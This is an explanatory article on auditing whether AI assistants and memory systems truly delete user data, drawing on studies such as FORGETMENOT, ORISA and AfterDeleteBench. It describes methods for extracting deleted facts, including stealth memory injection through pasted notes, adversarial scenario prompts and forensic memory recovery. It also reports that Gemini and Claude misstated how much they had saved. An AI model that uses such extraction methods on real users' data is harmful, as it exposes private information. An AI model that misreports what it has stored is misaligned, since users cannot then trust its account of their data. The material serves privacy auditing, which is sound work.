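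An auditor can find a remembered code more easily than a thief can, because the auditor planted it and knows what to look for. For each secret they had planted, Ameur and colleagues embedded the true sentence and 99 decoys with other numbers and words, then checked which was closest to a stored vector. After ordinary deletion, the true sentence was the closest match for 26 of the 35 secrets, whereas guessing would have found fewer than one on average. Some of these matches came from the vectors of summaries and facts, since they could still identify 8 secrets when encryption had made the original messages unreadable.

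The result doesn't prove that an embedding preserves the digits, because the decoys also had a different invented word, and that alone may have singled out the true sentence. To test the digits, an auditor should use decoys that differ from the true sentence only in the digits. A thief would also have to choose among 100,000 possible five-digit codes rather than 100 candidates, and nobody in these studies tested whether the right one would still rank first.

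### Deleted text in mem0's history table

Nobody needs to reconstruct deleted text if the software still stores it. Developers can add memory to assistants with mem0, an open-source memory layer that extracts facts from conversations and stores them with their embeddings. Ameur and colleagues ran version 2.2.1 on six user messages containing three secrets: a door code, the building manager's name and a confirmation number from a vet. mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for memories about the secrets and deleted the three they found. No live memory mentioned any of the secrets after that.

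All three secrets were still on disk. When mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table in history.db. The vector store's database file also still contained the secrets. In a longer run with 60 messages, the researchers deleted 20 memories and then found six secrets in history.db.

mem0 includes the history table by design, presumably so that developers can trace how a memory changed. But when a user asks it to delete the door code, the software saves another copy of the code in that table. A tester who only asked the assistant questions or read its list of memories would think the deletion had worked. Any audit of a memory system should therefore check for a change history.

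Databases can keep old text even without a history table. mem0 stores its history in SQLite, a small database. When SQLite deletes a row, it normally marks the space as free but leaves the old bytes there until new data overwrites them. In their main experiment, which used their own memory system, Ameur and colleagues still found all 35 secrets in the raw bytes of the files after ordinary deletion.

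### Deleted chats in a phone's memory

Some people run a model on their own phone so that no company receives their chats. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, describes ORISA, a tool built at the Georgia Institute of Technology that can recover deleted chats from such apps on Android. During a chat, the app's working memory holds the text, encoded as numbers called tokens, and the model's intermediate calculations on it. Deleting the chat removes the app's pointer to this data but does not overwrite the data. ORISA finds the data in a copy of the app's memory and turns the tokens back into text. It can also load the calculations into a new session of the same model, which an investigator can then question.

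In one test, the researchers gave 100 made-up project facts to a small Llama model in an app called ChatterUI. The model could process only 256 tokens at a time, so by the end only 14 facts were still available to it. After the researchers deleted the chat, the session that ORISA rebuilt recalled 26 facts, more than the original because ORISA had also found older parts of the chat that no longer fit within the model's token limit. Across 60 sessions with ten apps, the rebuilt sessions recalled 46 facts on average, compared with 27 available to the originals.

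The recovered text is better evidence than the rebuilt chatbot's answers, which can be invented. In a separate test, the researchers asked 150 questions about facts nobody had given the model. The rebuilt sessions invented answers to 26, the same number as the original sessions.

ORISA also needs favourable conditions. The researchers used a rooted phone, which gave them full administrative control, and copied the memory while the app was still running. New conversations overwrite the data. Keverenge (October 2026) notes in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* that the technique requires forensic access and does not show that chats can be recovered from cloud services in the same way. It therefore provides no evidence about whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot deletes chats from company servers.

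Users of those cloud assistants can still have copies on their own devices. TLP - The Digital Forensics Podcast tells investigators to look for traces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in browser caches and local storage. Clearing the browser history may leave some data behind. Forensic Focus' *DFIR News, 19 Nov 2026* (2026) reports that Chromium for Android, the open-source basis of Chrome, keeps a store with file names and contents after the user clears the history. GMDSOFT's *Android FCM Push Notification Artifacts* (2026) describes notification traces that remain in Google Play Services after a user deletes a messaging app. If an assistant app had sent Alice a reminder containing her code, it could conceivably leave the code there too.

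### The inventory

The table uses 74200 as its example but applies to any planted fact. For each row, the tester should record whether they found the fact, looked and did not find it, or could not check. The last two are easy to confuse, because a tester with only a user account can't look at embeddings, indexes, server caches, logs or backups. Separate checks are needed for the weights of any model that the company trained on the chat and for chats that a court has ordered the company to keep.

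| Copy | What creates it | What removes it | How long it may last | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | Alice types the code, and a reply may repeat it | Deleting every chat that contains it | Until she deletes those chats and the operator erases them | Search all chats, including archived ones, for the digits and the topic |
| Extracted fact | The model saves it from the chat | Deleting the saved memory | Often longer than the chat | Read the memory list; ask for the code in a new chat |
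| Daily summary | A background process condenses the day's chats | A memory reset, or an edit if the product allows one | Until the system rewrites or deletes it | Search the stored summaries for the digits and the topic |
| Profile | The system builds it from summaries | Deleting the entry and the summary behind it | Indefinitely; it can return at the next update | Read the profile after deletion and again after an update |
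| Embedding | The system converts each of these texts into numbers | The operator deletes it along with its text | Possibly longer than the text | Compare stored vectors with the true sentence and with decoys that differ only in the digits |
| Search index | The system adds the embedding to it | A clean-up or rebuild by the operator | Until then, or indefinitely if neither happens | Read the index files directly, since a normal query hides soft-deleted entries |
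| Change history and freed database space | The software records old text or leaves deleted bytes in place | The operator clears the history and overwrites the free space | Indefinitely for a history; until new data overwrites freed space | Search the raw bytes of every database file |
| Cache | The system keeps recent memories or answers for reuse | Expiry, or clearing by the operator | Usually a short time | Ask at once and again later; inspect the cache |
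| Log | The operator records prompts, replies or errors | The operator's deletion schedule | As long as that schedule allows | Search the logs for every date on which the assistant used the code |
| Backup | The operator copies the database | Expiry, or destroying the key if the operator encrypted it | Until the last backup containing the code expires | Restore a backup on a separate system and search it |
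| Connected app | Alice or the assistant puts the code in a calendar, email or file | Deleting it in the app and also in any chat that used it | Until she deletes it in both places | Search the app; ask the assistant again after disconnecting it |
| Alice's own device | A browser, notification or local AI app stores data | Clearing site and app data; closing a local AI app may free its working memory | From minutes in working memory to indefinitely on disk | Search browser and app storage; examine working memory with forensic tools |

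## Testing a deployed assistant from a user account

A tester with an ordinary user account can check whether an assistant still reveals a deleted fact. The tester plants invented details in new accounts, deletes those details by following the company's instructions, waits, and then asks the assistant about them. In *FORGETMENOT* (November 2026), Ismat Jarin, Tu Le and Athina Markopoulou did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot from Luka. To their knowledge, this was the first systematic audit of memory across several commercial assistants. Their choices at each step are instructive, including those that weaken their results.

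### Setting up the accounts

The test needs new accounts, because a personal account usually holds other chats from which the assistant could infer the fact. The tester should delete the fact from some accounts, keep it in others, and never enter it in the rest. The accounts should otherwise match, and all of them should go through the test on the same dates.

Information in the account profile can distort the results of a memory test. According to Replika's *Profile Information*, the chatbot remembers the name and gender entered at sign-up. ChatGPT may use the account name, and Gemini takes a user's general area from the IP address or from addresses in the Google Account. Testers therefore can't treat a correct answer about any of these details as evidence of memory. Jarin and her colleagues used account details that differed from those of their personas, the invented users whose lives they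 described to the assistants.

Some products are hard to test. The researchers first chose nine, but Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study, Mistral's free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok's bot detection blocked their software. They needed software because the companies' APIs don't include memory. After a person logged in and solved the CAPTCHAs, their program used the websites as a user would, typing questions and recording answers. A tester with a few dozen questions can type them by hand.

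### Planting details that nobody could guess

Suppose the tester asks for help with a notice for a choir named the Tamarind Larks, which rehearses at 19:10. The never-exposed account gets the same request for an unnamed choir. If the assistant later calls the choir the Tamarind Larks, the name almost certainly came from memory. Saying only that the choir meets in the evening is weak evidence of memory, because most choirs do.

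A canary, the fact a tester plants and later tries to recover, must be something the assistant will store. According to Anthropic, Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, and it saves health information only if the user opts in. If a tester planted a passport number in Claude and later failed to recover it, the result would not show whether deletion works, because Claude would never have saved the number. Each account should have its own canaries, so that the tester can trace a leak to one account. The canaries should include names, numbers and events, because assistants treat these differently.

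*FORGETMENOT* used two personas with 83 attributes each, in 11 categories that ranged from favourite food to suicide attempts. A language model wrote the values, with instructions to make them rare but plausible, such as a young adult with an unusual chronic illness. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that the values were hard to predict. Choosing unpredictable values works well for names and numbers, but gender, religion, relationship status and drinking habits have so few plausible values that an assistant can guess even a carefully chosen one by chance.

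The way a tester plants the details also affects what the assistant stores. In one condition of the study, each persona had about 13 ordinary chats and mentioned the details in passing while asking for help with an email or a budget, without ever asking the assistant to remember anything. In the other condition, called stealth memory injection, the persona pasted in a note or email containing a phrase such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. This raised the share of attributes that Copilot stored from 39.8% to 65.1%. ChatGPT's share rose only from 80.7% to 84.3%, because it already stored most of them. Ordinary chats are the better test of what happens to most users' information, because people rarely ask for the memories that assistants have of them. Explicitly asking the assistant to remember a detail gives the tester more control over what there is to delete.

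### Confirming that the assistant stored them

Before deleting anything, the tester should give the memory time to form, then check in a new chat that the assistant can recall each canary. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a pilot audit with six ChatGPT and Replika accounts, left one day between planting details such as a mock card number and asking about them. If the assistant can't recall a canary before deletion, the tester should exclude that canary from the results.

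An assistant's reply that it will remember something is no substitute for this check. After receiving the pasted notes, Gemini acknowledged saving 82.3% of the details, but the researchers later found evidence of only 44.6% of the attributes in its memory. Claude acknowledged saving 21.2%, but they found evidence of 47.0%. The two measures count slightly different things, but that can't explain errors this large in opposite directions.

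The assistant's answer to a recall check can become a new memory. In ChatGPT, running the check in a temporary chat in "Personalized" mode avoids this, although OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The tester should first confirm that a temporary chat recalls the canary as readily as an ordinary one. If it doesn't, the check will make deletion look more effective than it is.

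### Deleting by the documented route and waiting

The tester should follow the company's instructions step by step to learn what a user who did the same would get. *FORGETMENOT* tested three settings: with everything kept, with the chats deleted but saved memory kept, and with both deleted. The second setting shows what survives when a user does what many people would consider enough. On direct questions, deleting every chat only reduced the share of answers that revealed the right detail from 27.5% to 23.8% across the assistants.

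The researchers waited 48 hours after deletion. Companies warn that their systems need time to process deletions, and OpenAI allows up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, with exceptions for security and legal duties. If a user turns off "Reference chat history", what ChatGPT remembered from past chats is also due for deletion within 30 days. A test after two days shows what a user would experience that week, but only a test after the deadline can show whether the company completed the deletion. Both tests are worth running, with separate accounts for each date so that answers from the early test don't become new memories for the later one.

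### Asking in several ways

Companies, including OpenAI, Google and Replika, often suggest that users ask the assistant what it remembers. This is a weak test of deletion because the model sees only what the product has put into the prompt and mentions only some of it. When saved memory was kept, ChatGPT mentioned 26 of the 83 attributes when the researchers asked what it remembered and 59 when they asked about each attribute by name. Claude mentioned 5 and 21, respectively.

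A tester should therefore use several kinds of question. For the choir, they might be:

- **Direct:** "Do you remember my choir's name? If so, tell me exactly."
- **Task:** "Write a notice for my choir's next rehearsal."
- **Completion:** "Urgent, just the value, no introduction: my choir's name is..."
- **Scenario:** a story in which the owner of the account, or someone with permission, needs the name at once.

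*FORGETMENOT* used direct questions, tasks, completions and scenarios, and grouped the last three as adversarial. When all information was kept, direct questions revealed the most overall (27.5%), followed by tasks (20.0%), completions (17.4%) and scenarios (12.2%). But the methods did not all reveal the same facts. Replika never revealed health details in answer to direct questions but always did in tasks, and Copilot disclosed the persona's age only in a task. A tester using direct questions alone would have missed both disclosures.

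Test tasks can also involve actions, such as sending emails. When the researchers had Gemini do this with its memory on, 31.9% of the details they were looking for reached the recipient, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. They did not repeat the test after deletion, but a tester could.

Each question should go in a new chat and should not contain the canary. Once an assistant has named the Tamarind Larks, any later answer in that chat can repeat the name from the conversation. Judging by its totals, *FORGETMENOT* averaged about 20 turns per test chat, so one disclosure could have led to others.

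### Scoring the answers

Answers fall into four groups: the assistant gives no information, indicates that it has information without revealing it, gives the right value, or gives a wrong one. Wrong values are worth counting separately because they show how readily the assistant guesses.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to sort the answers. It agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500, which is accurate enough to measure a rate near 27% but not one near zero. Each product gave 498 direct answers in each condition (two personas × 83 attributes × three repeats), so Claude's lowest rate on these questions, 0.6%, represents three answers. With a 1% error rate, GPT-4.1 would mislabel about five. When the rate is this low, someone should read every answer counted as a leak.

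### What *FORGETMENOT* found

The study covers about 3,800 chat sessions from June and July 2026. It found that the memory users can see is a poor guide to what an assistant can reveal. After the ordinary chats were deleted and saved memory was kept, the assistants' answers to direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible lists contained, averaged over the five products. The gap varied widely by product. Claude's list contained as many attributes as its answers revealed. ChatGPT's list contained 39.8% of the attributes, while its answers revealed 71.1%. Gemini and Copilot displayed no memories, so everything they revealed counted as hidden. An attribute counted as revealed if the assistant got it right even once in several tries, so lucky guesses may have widened the gap.

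The next table gives the share of answers that contained the right detail. "Before" means the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memories, and "after" means they had tried to delete both. The "before" figures for Replika are derived from the five-product averages.

| Product | Ordinary chats: direct, before | Direct, after | Adversarial, after | Pasted notes: direct, before | Direct, after | Adversarial, after |
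| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% | about 21% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

After ordinary chats, deleting saved memory cut Claude's disclosures on direct questions by about 94%, but ChatGPT's by only about a quarter. All five products leaked some information. ChatGPT still revealed details such as a persona's ulcerative colitis, H-1B work visa and estrangement from parents. Replika still revealed mental-health details in about 69% of answers on that subject.

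### Other explanations for the percentages

*FORGETMENOT* describes no control accounts that were never given the personal facts, which is its most serious weakness. Without them, we don't know how often ChatGPT would have guessed a persona's religion or drinking habit correctly. If it never would have, about three quarters of the effect of saved memory survived deletion, but if it would have been right in 20% of answers, less than half did. Guessing could also explain why leaks after ordinary chats were most common for life events (20.0%) and much rarer for identifiers such as passport numbers, which no assistant could guess. However, identifiers may have leaked less because the assistants had stored few of them to begin with.

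Guessing is unlikely to account for most of ChatGPT's 26.7%. Few assistants would name ulcerative colitis by chance. If ChatGPT had been guessing, the urgent demands for a value should also have produced more correct answers than the direct questions, but the adversarial questions as a group produced far fewer. The missing comparison matters more for Claude and Gemini, whose rates are so low that a few lucky guesses could account for much of them.

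For ChatGPT, the bigger uncertainty is whether deletion had failed or had not finished. Information that ChatGPT derived from past chats might still have been awaiting erasure after 48 hours. The researchers deleted all chats and saved memories, but they do not mention the memory summary, which OpenAI now lists among the places to clear. OpenAI began rolling out the rebuilt memory that uses this summary in June 2026, just as the study began. If the test accounts had it, some of the leaks may have come from a summary that the researchers had not cleared. Such leaks would still matter because users could easily make the same mistake, but they would point to confusing controls rather than failed deletion.

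Gemini's drop from 10.3% to 0.0% is hard to attribute to the delete button. Google's instructions described an option to delete all memories, but the researchers could not find it, so they deleted the chats instead, as they had in the previous setting. Extra time or the removal of test chats in which Gemini had repeated the details may explain the drop. The study did not test the memory summary that Google now offers, which eligible users can edit and delete.

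Copilot's results are the strangest. Deletion removed almost nothing after ordinary chats but nearly everything after pasted notes. This may be because Copilot displayed no saved memories after the ordinary chats, so "delete all" had nothing listed to delete, but displayed a long list after the pasted notes. That does not explain why deletion also seems to have removed most of the unlisted attributes that Copilot revealed after the pasted notes. Another possibility is that deletion failed in one or two accounts and worked in the others.

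A simpler possible explanation for Replika's leaks is that the details came from chats that were still there. According to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations*, users can't delete their whole message history without deleting the account. If so, the problem is that Replika lacks a control users need, not that an existing control failed.

The figures also apply only to free accounts in the summer of 2026. Claude can search past chats only for paying users, so testing a free account can't reveal whether a fact comes back that way. Anthropic and Microsoft have since changed how memory works in their assistants. The study includes no response from the five companies, and none seems to have published one. An engineer with access to the test accounts could probably answer most of these questions in an afternoon.

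Two days after the researchers deleted every chat and saved memory, ChatGPT produced specific medical and family details that it was very unlikely to have guessed. It is not yet known how often this happens to ordinary users, or whether it still happens after 30 days.

### How many questions are enough

A single answer that names the Tamarind Larks is enough to show that deletion failed in that account. Silence is weaker evidence. If each answer has a probability p of revealing the canary, the chance that n independent answers all miss it is

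**(1 − p)ⁿ**

Testers usually use 95% confidence, which means finding the leak rate p at which the chance of seeing no leak in n answers is 5%. With 200 answers and no leak, p is about 1.5%, so the true rate is probably below 1.5%. A quick approximation for p is 3 / n.

A tester can use the same formula to plan how many questions to ask. A 95% chance of seeing at least one leak takes 59 questions if the true rate is 5%, about 500 if it is 0.6% (the figure for Claude), and nearly 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.6%, a tester who asked only 200 questions would see no leak 30% of the time and might well report that deletion worked.

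All of this assumes independent answers, and repeated questions about one fact are not independent. Suppose the tester asks for the choir's name 200 times in one account. If deletion removed the name, every answer will miss. If it didn't, many will probably be right. The 200 answers show quite precisely how readily the assistant mentions that name, but they are evidence about only one deletion. Statisticians adjust for this by working out an effective number of answers:

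**n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of answers about each fact, and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The 498 direct answers in each condition of *FORGETMENOT* came from 166 facts, 83 for each persona, with three answers per fact. If the three answers about each fact always agreed, the effective number of answers would be 166. Gemini's observed rate of zero would then be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, compared with 0.6% if all the answers were independent.

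Even 166 may be too high, because "delete all" is a single action that covers every fact in the account, and if it fails, it may fail for all of them together. In that case, the sample size is the number of accounts, which is probably two for each percentage in the table, since there were two personas. At the same 95% standard, two successful deletions are compatible with a control that fails in up to 78% of accounts. A tester would need 59 accounts without a failure to bring that limit below 5%.

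With a budget of 600 questions, asking 10 in each of 60 accounts is therefore better than asking 300 in each of two. Using more accounts takes more work, since each needs its own planting conversations, waiting period and login, and a company may object to one person opening 60 accounts. *FORGETMENOT* took about 400 hours of running time with far fewer accounts. A group of volunteers who each run the same short test on their own new account would avoid most of these problems, and would also show whether results differ between countries and plans.

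### Users' reports of returning memories

In *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes deleting a long personal profile, which included family details, places and physical appearance, and telling ChatGPT in a chat to erase everything. The user says the whole list came back in every new chat and blames a cache on OpenAI's servers. A cache could be the cause, but the post does not mention deleting the original chats. ChatGPT can draw on those chats again, so the list could also have come back with the product working as documented.

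Another user came closer to a proper test. *GPT-4o quoted deleted GPT-5 content*, a Hacker News discussion from August 2025, describes how the user typed a unique phrase into a chat with GPT-5, deleted the chat, and then asked GPT-4o a vague question in a new chat. GPT-4o quoted the phrase exactly. This surprised the user because the two models were supposed to have separate memories, but memory belongs to the product rather than the model, so switching models does not prevent recall. The unique phrase makes a coincidence unlikely, but the user does not say whether ChatGPT had saved the phrase as a separate memory or how much time passed between the deletion and the question.

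A reply in *Confused about how much data GPT remembers across sessions*, also on OpenAI's forum, offers other ordinary explanations. Besides keeping a separate saved memory, ChatGPT can learn a name again during normal use, and an update can switch memory back on. A user who sees a deleted fact return can rarely rule these out afterwards. But these reports come from people with years of real history in their accounts, which tests with fresh accounts don't represent well, so the reports are worth following up even though none proves a fault.

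To confirm such a report, a tester would first note the plan, the settings and the date, then search every place the user can see for the returning fact, from archived chats to connected apps. If the sources listed below a ChatGPT reply include one that the user forgot to delete, that would explain why the fact returned. If nothing turns up, the tester can plant a new canary in the same account, delete it by the documented route and ask about it after two days and again after 30. This step should come before trying to reproduce the problem elsewhere, because the user's account may have a fault that new accounts lack. A canary that came back after the deadline, in an account with no remaining copy that the user could see, would be strong evidence. If it also came back in several new accounts, and never appeared in accounts that had not received it, the company could reproduce the fault and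 would find it hard to dismiss.

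## Testing a memory system with access to its internals

When a deleted fact comes back in ChatGPT, an outside tester can rarely tell which stored copy supplied it, and the company may update the model during the test. A developer, or an inspector with the same access, can keep the model at one version, read the memory stores before and after deletion, and run two copies of the system that differ in a single event. They can also switch off one component at a time to find out where the fact came from.

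### Switching off one component at a time

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested a model that its developers had trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They asked it each question three times: with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the lookup switched off. A correct answer without the lookup must come from the weights. If, after the deletion, the model is right only when the lookup is on, it has used another database entry.

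Across 12,228 deletions, the model produced the deleted fact from its weights 0.11% of the time. With the lookup on, it still answered correctly in 0.7% of cases with its original database, and in 13.6% with a database the researchers had filled with near-duplicates, such as an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government. This is arguably not a failure of deletion, since a database that had never held the deleted entry would contain the same near-duplicates, but a tester who saw only the answers couldn't have known that.

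*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for comparing memory systems, from the Quebec AI institute Mila and Mozilla. It keeps the agent (the model and the software that runs it) fixed while the tester swaps the memory system behind it. The framework logs every memory operation, message and tool call, so a tester can trace any score back to the input the model received. To test deletion, Goel and colleagues ask each question before and after a deletion request and count a success only if the agent could supply the fact beforehand.

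In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) copied a running agent, including its plans and cached calculations, after it had read the fact to be deleted, so that every deletion method started from the same state. They compared the results with those from an agent that never saw the fact, produced by rerunning the session with only that fact removed. This is a stricter never-exposed control than a second ChatGPT account, whose conversations will diverge from the original after the first reply.

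### A secret that survives in a summary

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Ehsan Saleh and four colleagues at Ohio State University used paired runs to study a failure in which a summary remains after the message it came from is deleted. They invented 200 profiles, each with a secret code and some background facts, and ran each profile in two worlds. In the exposed world, the system receives a message with the code and builds a summary, and the researchers then delete only the source record, the message itself (source deletion). In the clean world, a neutral message replaces the one with the code, and everything else is the same.

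The model then gets the remaining memory in its prompt and a single question of the form "What is my...?" It is not given the original conversation. The software builds the summary without a model, by sorting the stored messages and copying their text word for word, so the summary normally still contains the code.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the exact code for 136 of the 200 exposed profiles (68%) and for none of the 200 clean ones. In another 200 profiles, with names and templates that were not in the development material, it recovered 64% of the codes, and again none from the clean versions. It also recovered none when the system used flat memory, which keeps individual messages and makes no summary, so the summary was the source of the leaks.

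The 68% is an average over four kinds of profile, with 50 of each. Qwen recovered 48 codes when one message stated the code, 38 when several messages restated it, all 50 when related clues accompanied it, and none when the code's parts were spread over separate messages. Without that last kind, the rate would be 91%, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of profiles.

More elaborate questioning added little. A fixed script of up to ten questions reached 73.5%, and so did two questioning programs trained by reinforcement learning. Across all strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question. In the audit of commercial assistants by Jarin and her colleagues, by contrast, different kinds of question revealed different facts, probably because commercial products select what to put in the prompt, whereas here the model could usually read the whole memory whatever the question.

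### Rebuilding a code from its parts

Breaking up a secret does not necessarily protect it, despite Qwen's failure with the scattered codes. Saleh and his colleagues tested this with new codes made of a region, a word and a number. After deletion, the three labelled parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, but the complete code appeared nowhere in the memory that the models could read. Mistral-7B still rebuilt it in 99% and 86% of cases on two sets of 104 profiles, Phi-3-medium in 92% on both, and Qwen in 82% and 62%.

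On one set, Qwen's recovery rate, the share of questions that reveal the deleted information, was higher with the parts (82%) than with a complete copy of the code (54%). The rate must therefore depend on how each model handles the prompt and the answer format, as well as on how much information survived, so small differences between models or memory designs mean little.

The researchers then left out the number. No model produced a complete code, but the region and the word each appeared in 69 to 104 of the 104 replies, depending on the model and the set. A test for only the exact code would have reported perfect deletion. Partial leaks can do harm. If a thief learns the first three digits of Alice's door code, 74200, they have 100 codes left to try instead of 100,000. Testers should therefore score the parts of a secret separately. The surviving parts here stated pieces of the code outright,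 whereas *MemCut* covers secrets that a reader can infer from records that never state them.

### Replies that contained the secret but scored zero

In *AfterDeleteBench*, the researchers originally prompted the model to put its answer in a nested field, but their scoring program looked for it one level higher. Qwen often put it there anyway, so the mismatch had little effect on its scores. Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero with the same prompt. The researchers had not kept the raw replies from those runs, so nobody can tell whether the two models revealed the codes.

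They repeated the test with 104 profiles and kept the replies. Both models again scored zero under the mismatched format, but Mistral's raw replies contained the code in 77 cases and Phi-3's in 78. Once the prompt asked for the field that the program read, the models' scores rose to 72% and 75%.

Stronger models have the same problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, a better program for reading the stored answers raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a model that scored 1.0% on a cybersecurity test where the median for its peers was 91.9%. It had returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions because of the prompt's wording. An error like this makes a model look bad on an ordinary benchmark, so its developer has good reason to complain, but in a deletion test it makes the product look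 good and may well go unnoticed.

Testers should therefore keep every raw reply and search it for the secret, regardless of the official score. This search gives few false alarms when the secrets are invented codes. In the 200-profile comparison of the two answer formats, no clean-world reply contained a code. The search does miss paraphrases. Testers should also count empty and unreadable replies separately, because they are not evidence that the model forgot anything.

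A run in which the system did not delete the secret, like the kept account in a live test, would also have exposed the scoring fault, because Mistral would probably have scored zero even with the original message still in memory.

### Disclosure, write-back and recall in a new session

If an assistant reveals a deleted code and the system saves that reply, the code is back in memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. They treat preventing it as a separate requirement from removing the stored copies, partly because a model can also regenerate a fact from its weights and save it.

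*AfterDeleteBench* separately measures whether the model reveals the code, whether the system saves it again, and whether the model reveals it in a new session that contains nothing from the earlier conversation. A single combined score would be misleading. The model can disclose the code without the system saving it again, and that disclosure counts on its own. The model can also reveal the code in a new session even though the system never saved it again, because the old summary still contains it.

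To test the effect of saving, the researchers copied the system after the disclosure and continued it with and without a write to memory. Qwen had revealed the code for 76 profiles in one set. In a new session, it revealed 64 of those codes without the write and all 76 with it. The write made no difference for Mistral on that set (72 of 74 either way) and almost none for Phi-3.

These effects are small because the summary still held the code in both versions. Write-back would matter more if the operator later removed the summary, because the new copy would probably remain. The system would have recorded that copy as coming from the later conversation, not the deleted message. *AfterDeleteBench* doesn't test that sequence. Its software also proposes the write, so the results don't measure how often an assistant would save a recovered fact on its own.

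The mismatched answer format distorted the official scores here too. When the researchers used it in the new session, saving the code appeared to reduce Qwen's recall from 72 to 55 of the 76 profiles, but the raw replies contained the code all 76 times in both versions.

Goel and colleagues' framework has modes in which the agent can read memory but not add to it, so that test questions don't become memories. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise saved none of the answers to their test questions. This is the right choice for measuring deletion, but it means write-back needs a separate test.

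### Removing descendants and filtering new memories

Saleh and his colleagues tried two remedies. The first uses lineage, the record of which memories the system made from which earlier ones. It removes every summary that drew on the deleted message, then rebuilds each one from the remaining messages. The second filters new memories. It keeps a keyed fingerprint of the code, a short value computed from the code and a secret key, and rejects any new memory that matches exactly.

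The table gives Qwen's results on 200 exposed profiles, using the scripted questions. All the rates in the clean world were zero.

| Step taken besides deleting the message | Model reveals the code | System saves it again | New session reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
| Filter on new memories | 73.5% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Removal of recorded descendants | 0% | 0% | 0% |

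The filter stopped every write but prevented no disclosures. It also seems to have raised recall in the new session from 51% to 68%, though the answer format probably explains this increase too. These runs used the mismatched version, and the researchers did not keep the replies.

Because the filter compares exact text, it would let through "7 4 2 0 0". In 20 trials, it accepted every value that resembled a protected code, including some that differed by one character. That is correct if the new value is harmless, but a slightly altered copy of the secret would also pass. The operator must also keep the fingerprint of something the user wanted deleted. Anyone who obtained the fingerprint and the key could try all 100,000 possible five-digit codes in moments.

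Removing the data from derived copies also worked when a model wrote the summaries. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, researchers planted codes in 50 chat histories and had Gemma 3 12B reduce the histories to key facts. Deleting only the original text left 21% of the codes recoverable. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text reduced this to zero, as did deleting the code from the summary or replacing it with a redaction mark.

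Recovery was 21% both after deletion and when the researchers deleted nothing, so residual influence was 1. The rate was low only because the summaries had already left out most of the codes. It therefore doesn't show that deletion worked better than in *AfterDeleteBench*, which reports 68% recovery but has no baseline without deletion.

Removing everything derived from a fact can also delete too much. When Yao and colleagues did this in a running agent, along with removing the fact itself, the leaks stopped, but the agent still chose different actions from the twin that had never seen the fact. The agent had lost plans and summaries that the twin still had. When they instead reran the session without the fact, starting from the point where it first appeared, the two agents matched.

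*AfterDeleteBench* rebuilds its summaries for much the same reason. The system then passed all 100 checks on ordinary tasks, but these were easy to pass because none of the tasks depended on information from the deleted message. Ameur and colleagues use encryption for the same goal, tying the key for each derived memory to the keys of its sources.

### How well the results carry over to real memory systems

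The perfect score for removing descendants follows almost directly from the design of *AfterDeleteBench*. The benchmark's software records every source of every summary, so it can always identify what to remove. A real system with gaps in its lineage records would miss some copies, and the benchmark can't measure how many.

Copying text word for word also makes the secret unusually easy to recover. Model-written summaries may drop a random code, as most of Gemma's did. They would probably keep a fact that is useful in later conversations, such as a vegetarian diet, so the 68% may be too high for codes but not for the things people usually want deleted. But diets and preferences can reappear in different words, which an exact-match test would not count.

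The three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those in current assistants. A stronger model should be better at finding a code in its prompt, but it may also refuse to reveal the code. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, GPT-4o-mini revealed codes when asked plainly, but never when the prompt was written as a developer's debugging command.

Xie and colleagues come closer to current practice. They tested six memory systems, most of them with three newer models, on 135 requests to forget ordinary facts in long invented conversations. Each conversation had a control version in which small talk replaced the request. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, mem0 answered 90% of the questions about those facts correctly in the control version, but passed only 8.5% of the forgetting questions after the requests. The highest pass rate on the forgetting questions for any memory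 system was 41%, for LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

At most 1.5% of requests (two out of 135) passed every check. This figure makes the results look worse than they are, because to pass, a system had to forget each fact it was asked to forget, withstand five kinds of attempt to extract it, and still remember three unrelated facts. A single memory lapse in the control version was enough to fail the request. The rates for individual questions are a fairer measure, though they are also poor.

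Access to the software let the researchers explain most of the failures. The simplest system had no way to delete anything and stored each deletion request as another message, including any fact the request named. SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. LangMem could remove notes only because the researchers turned on a feature that is off by default.

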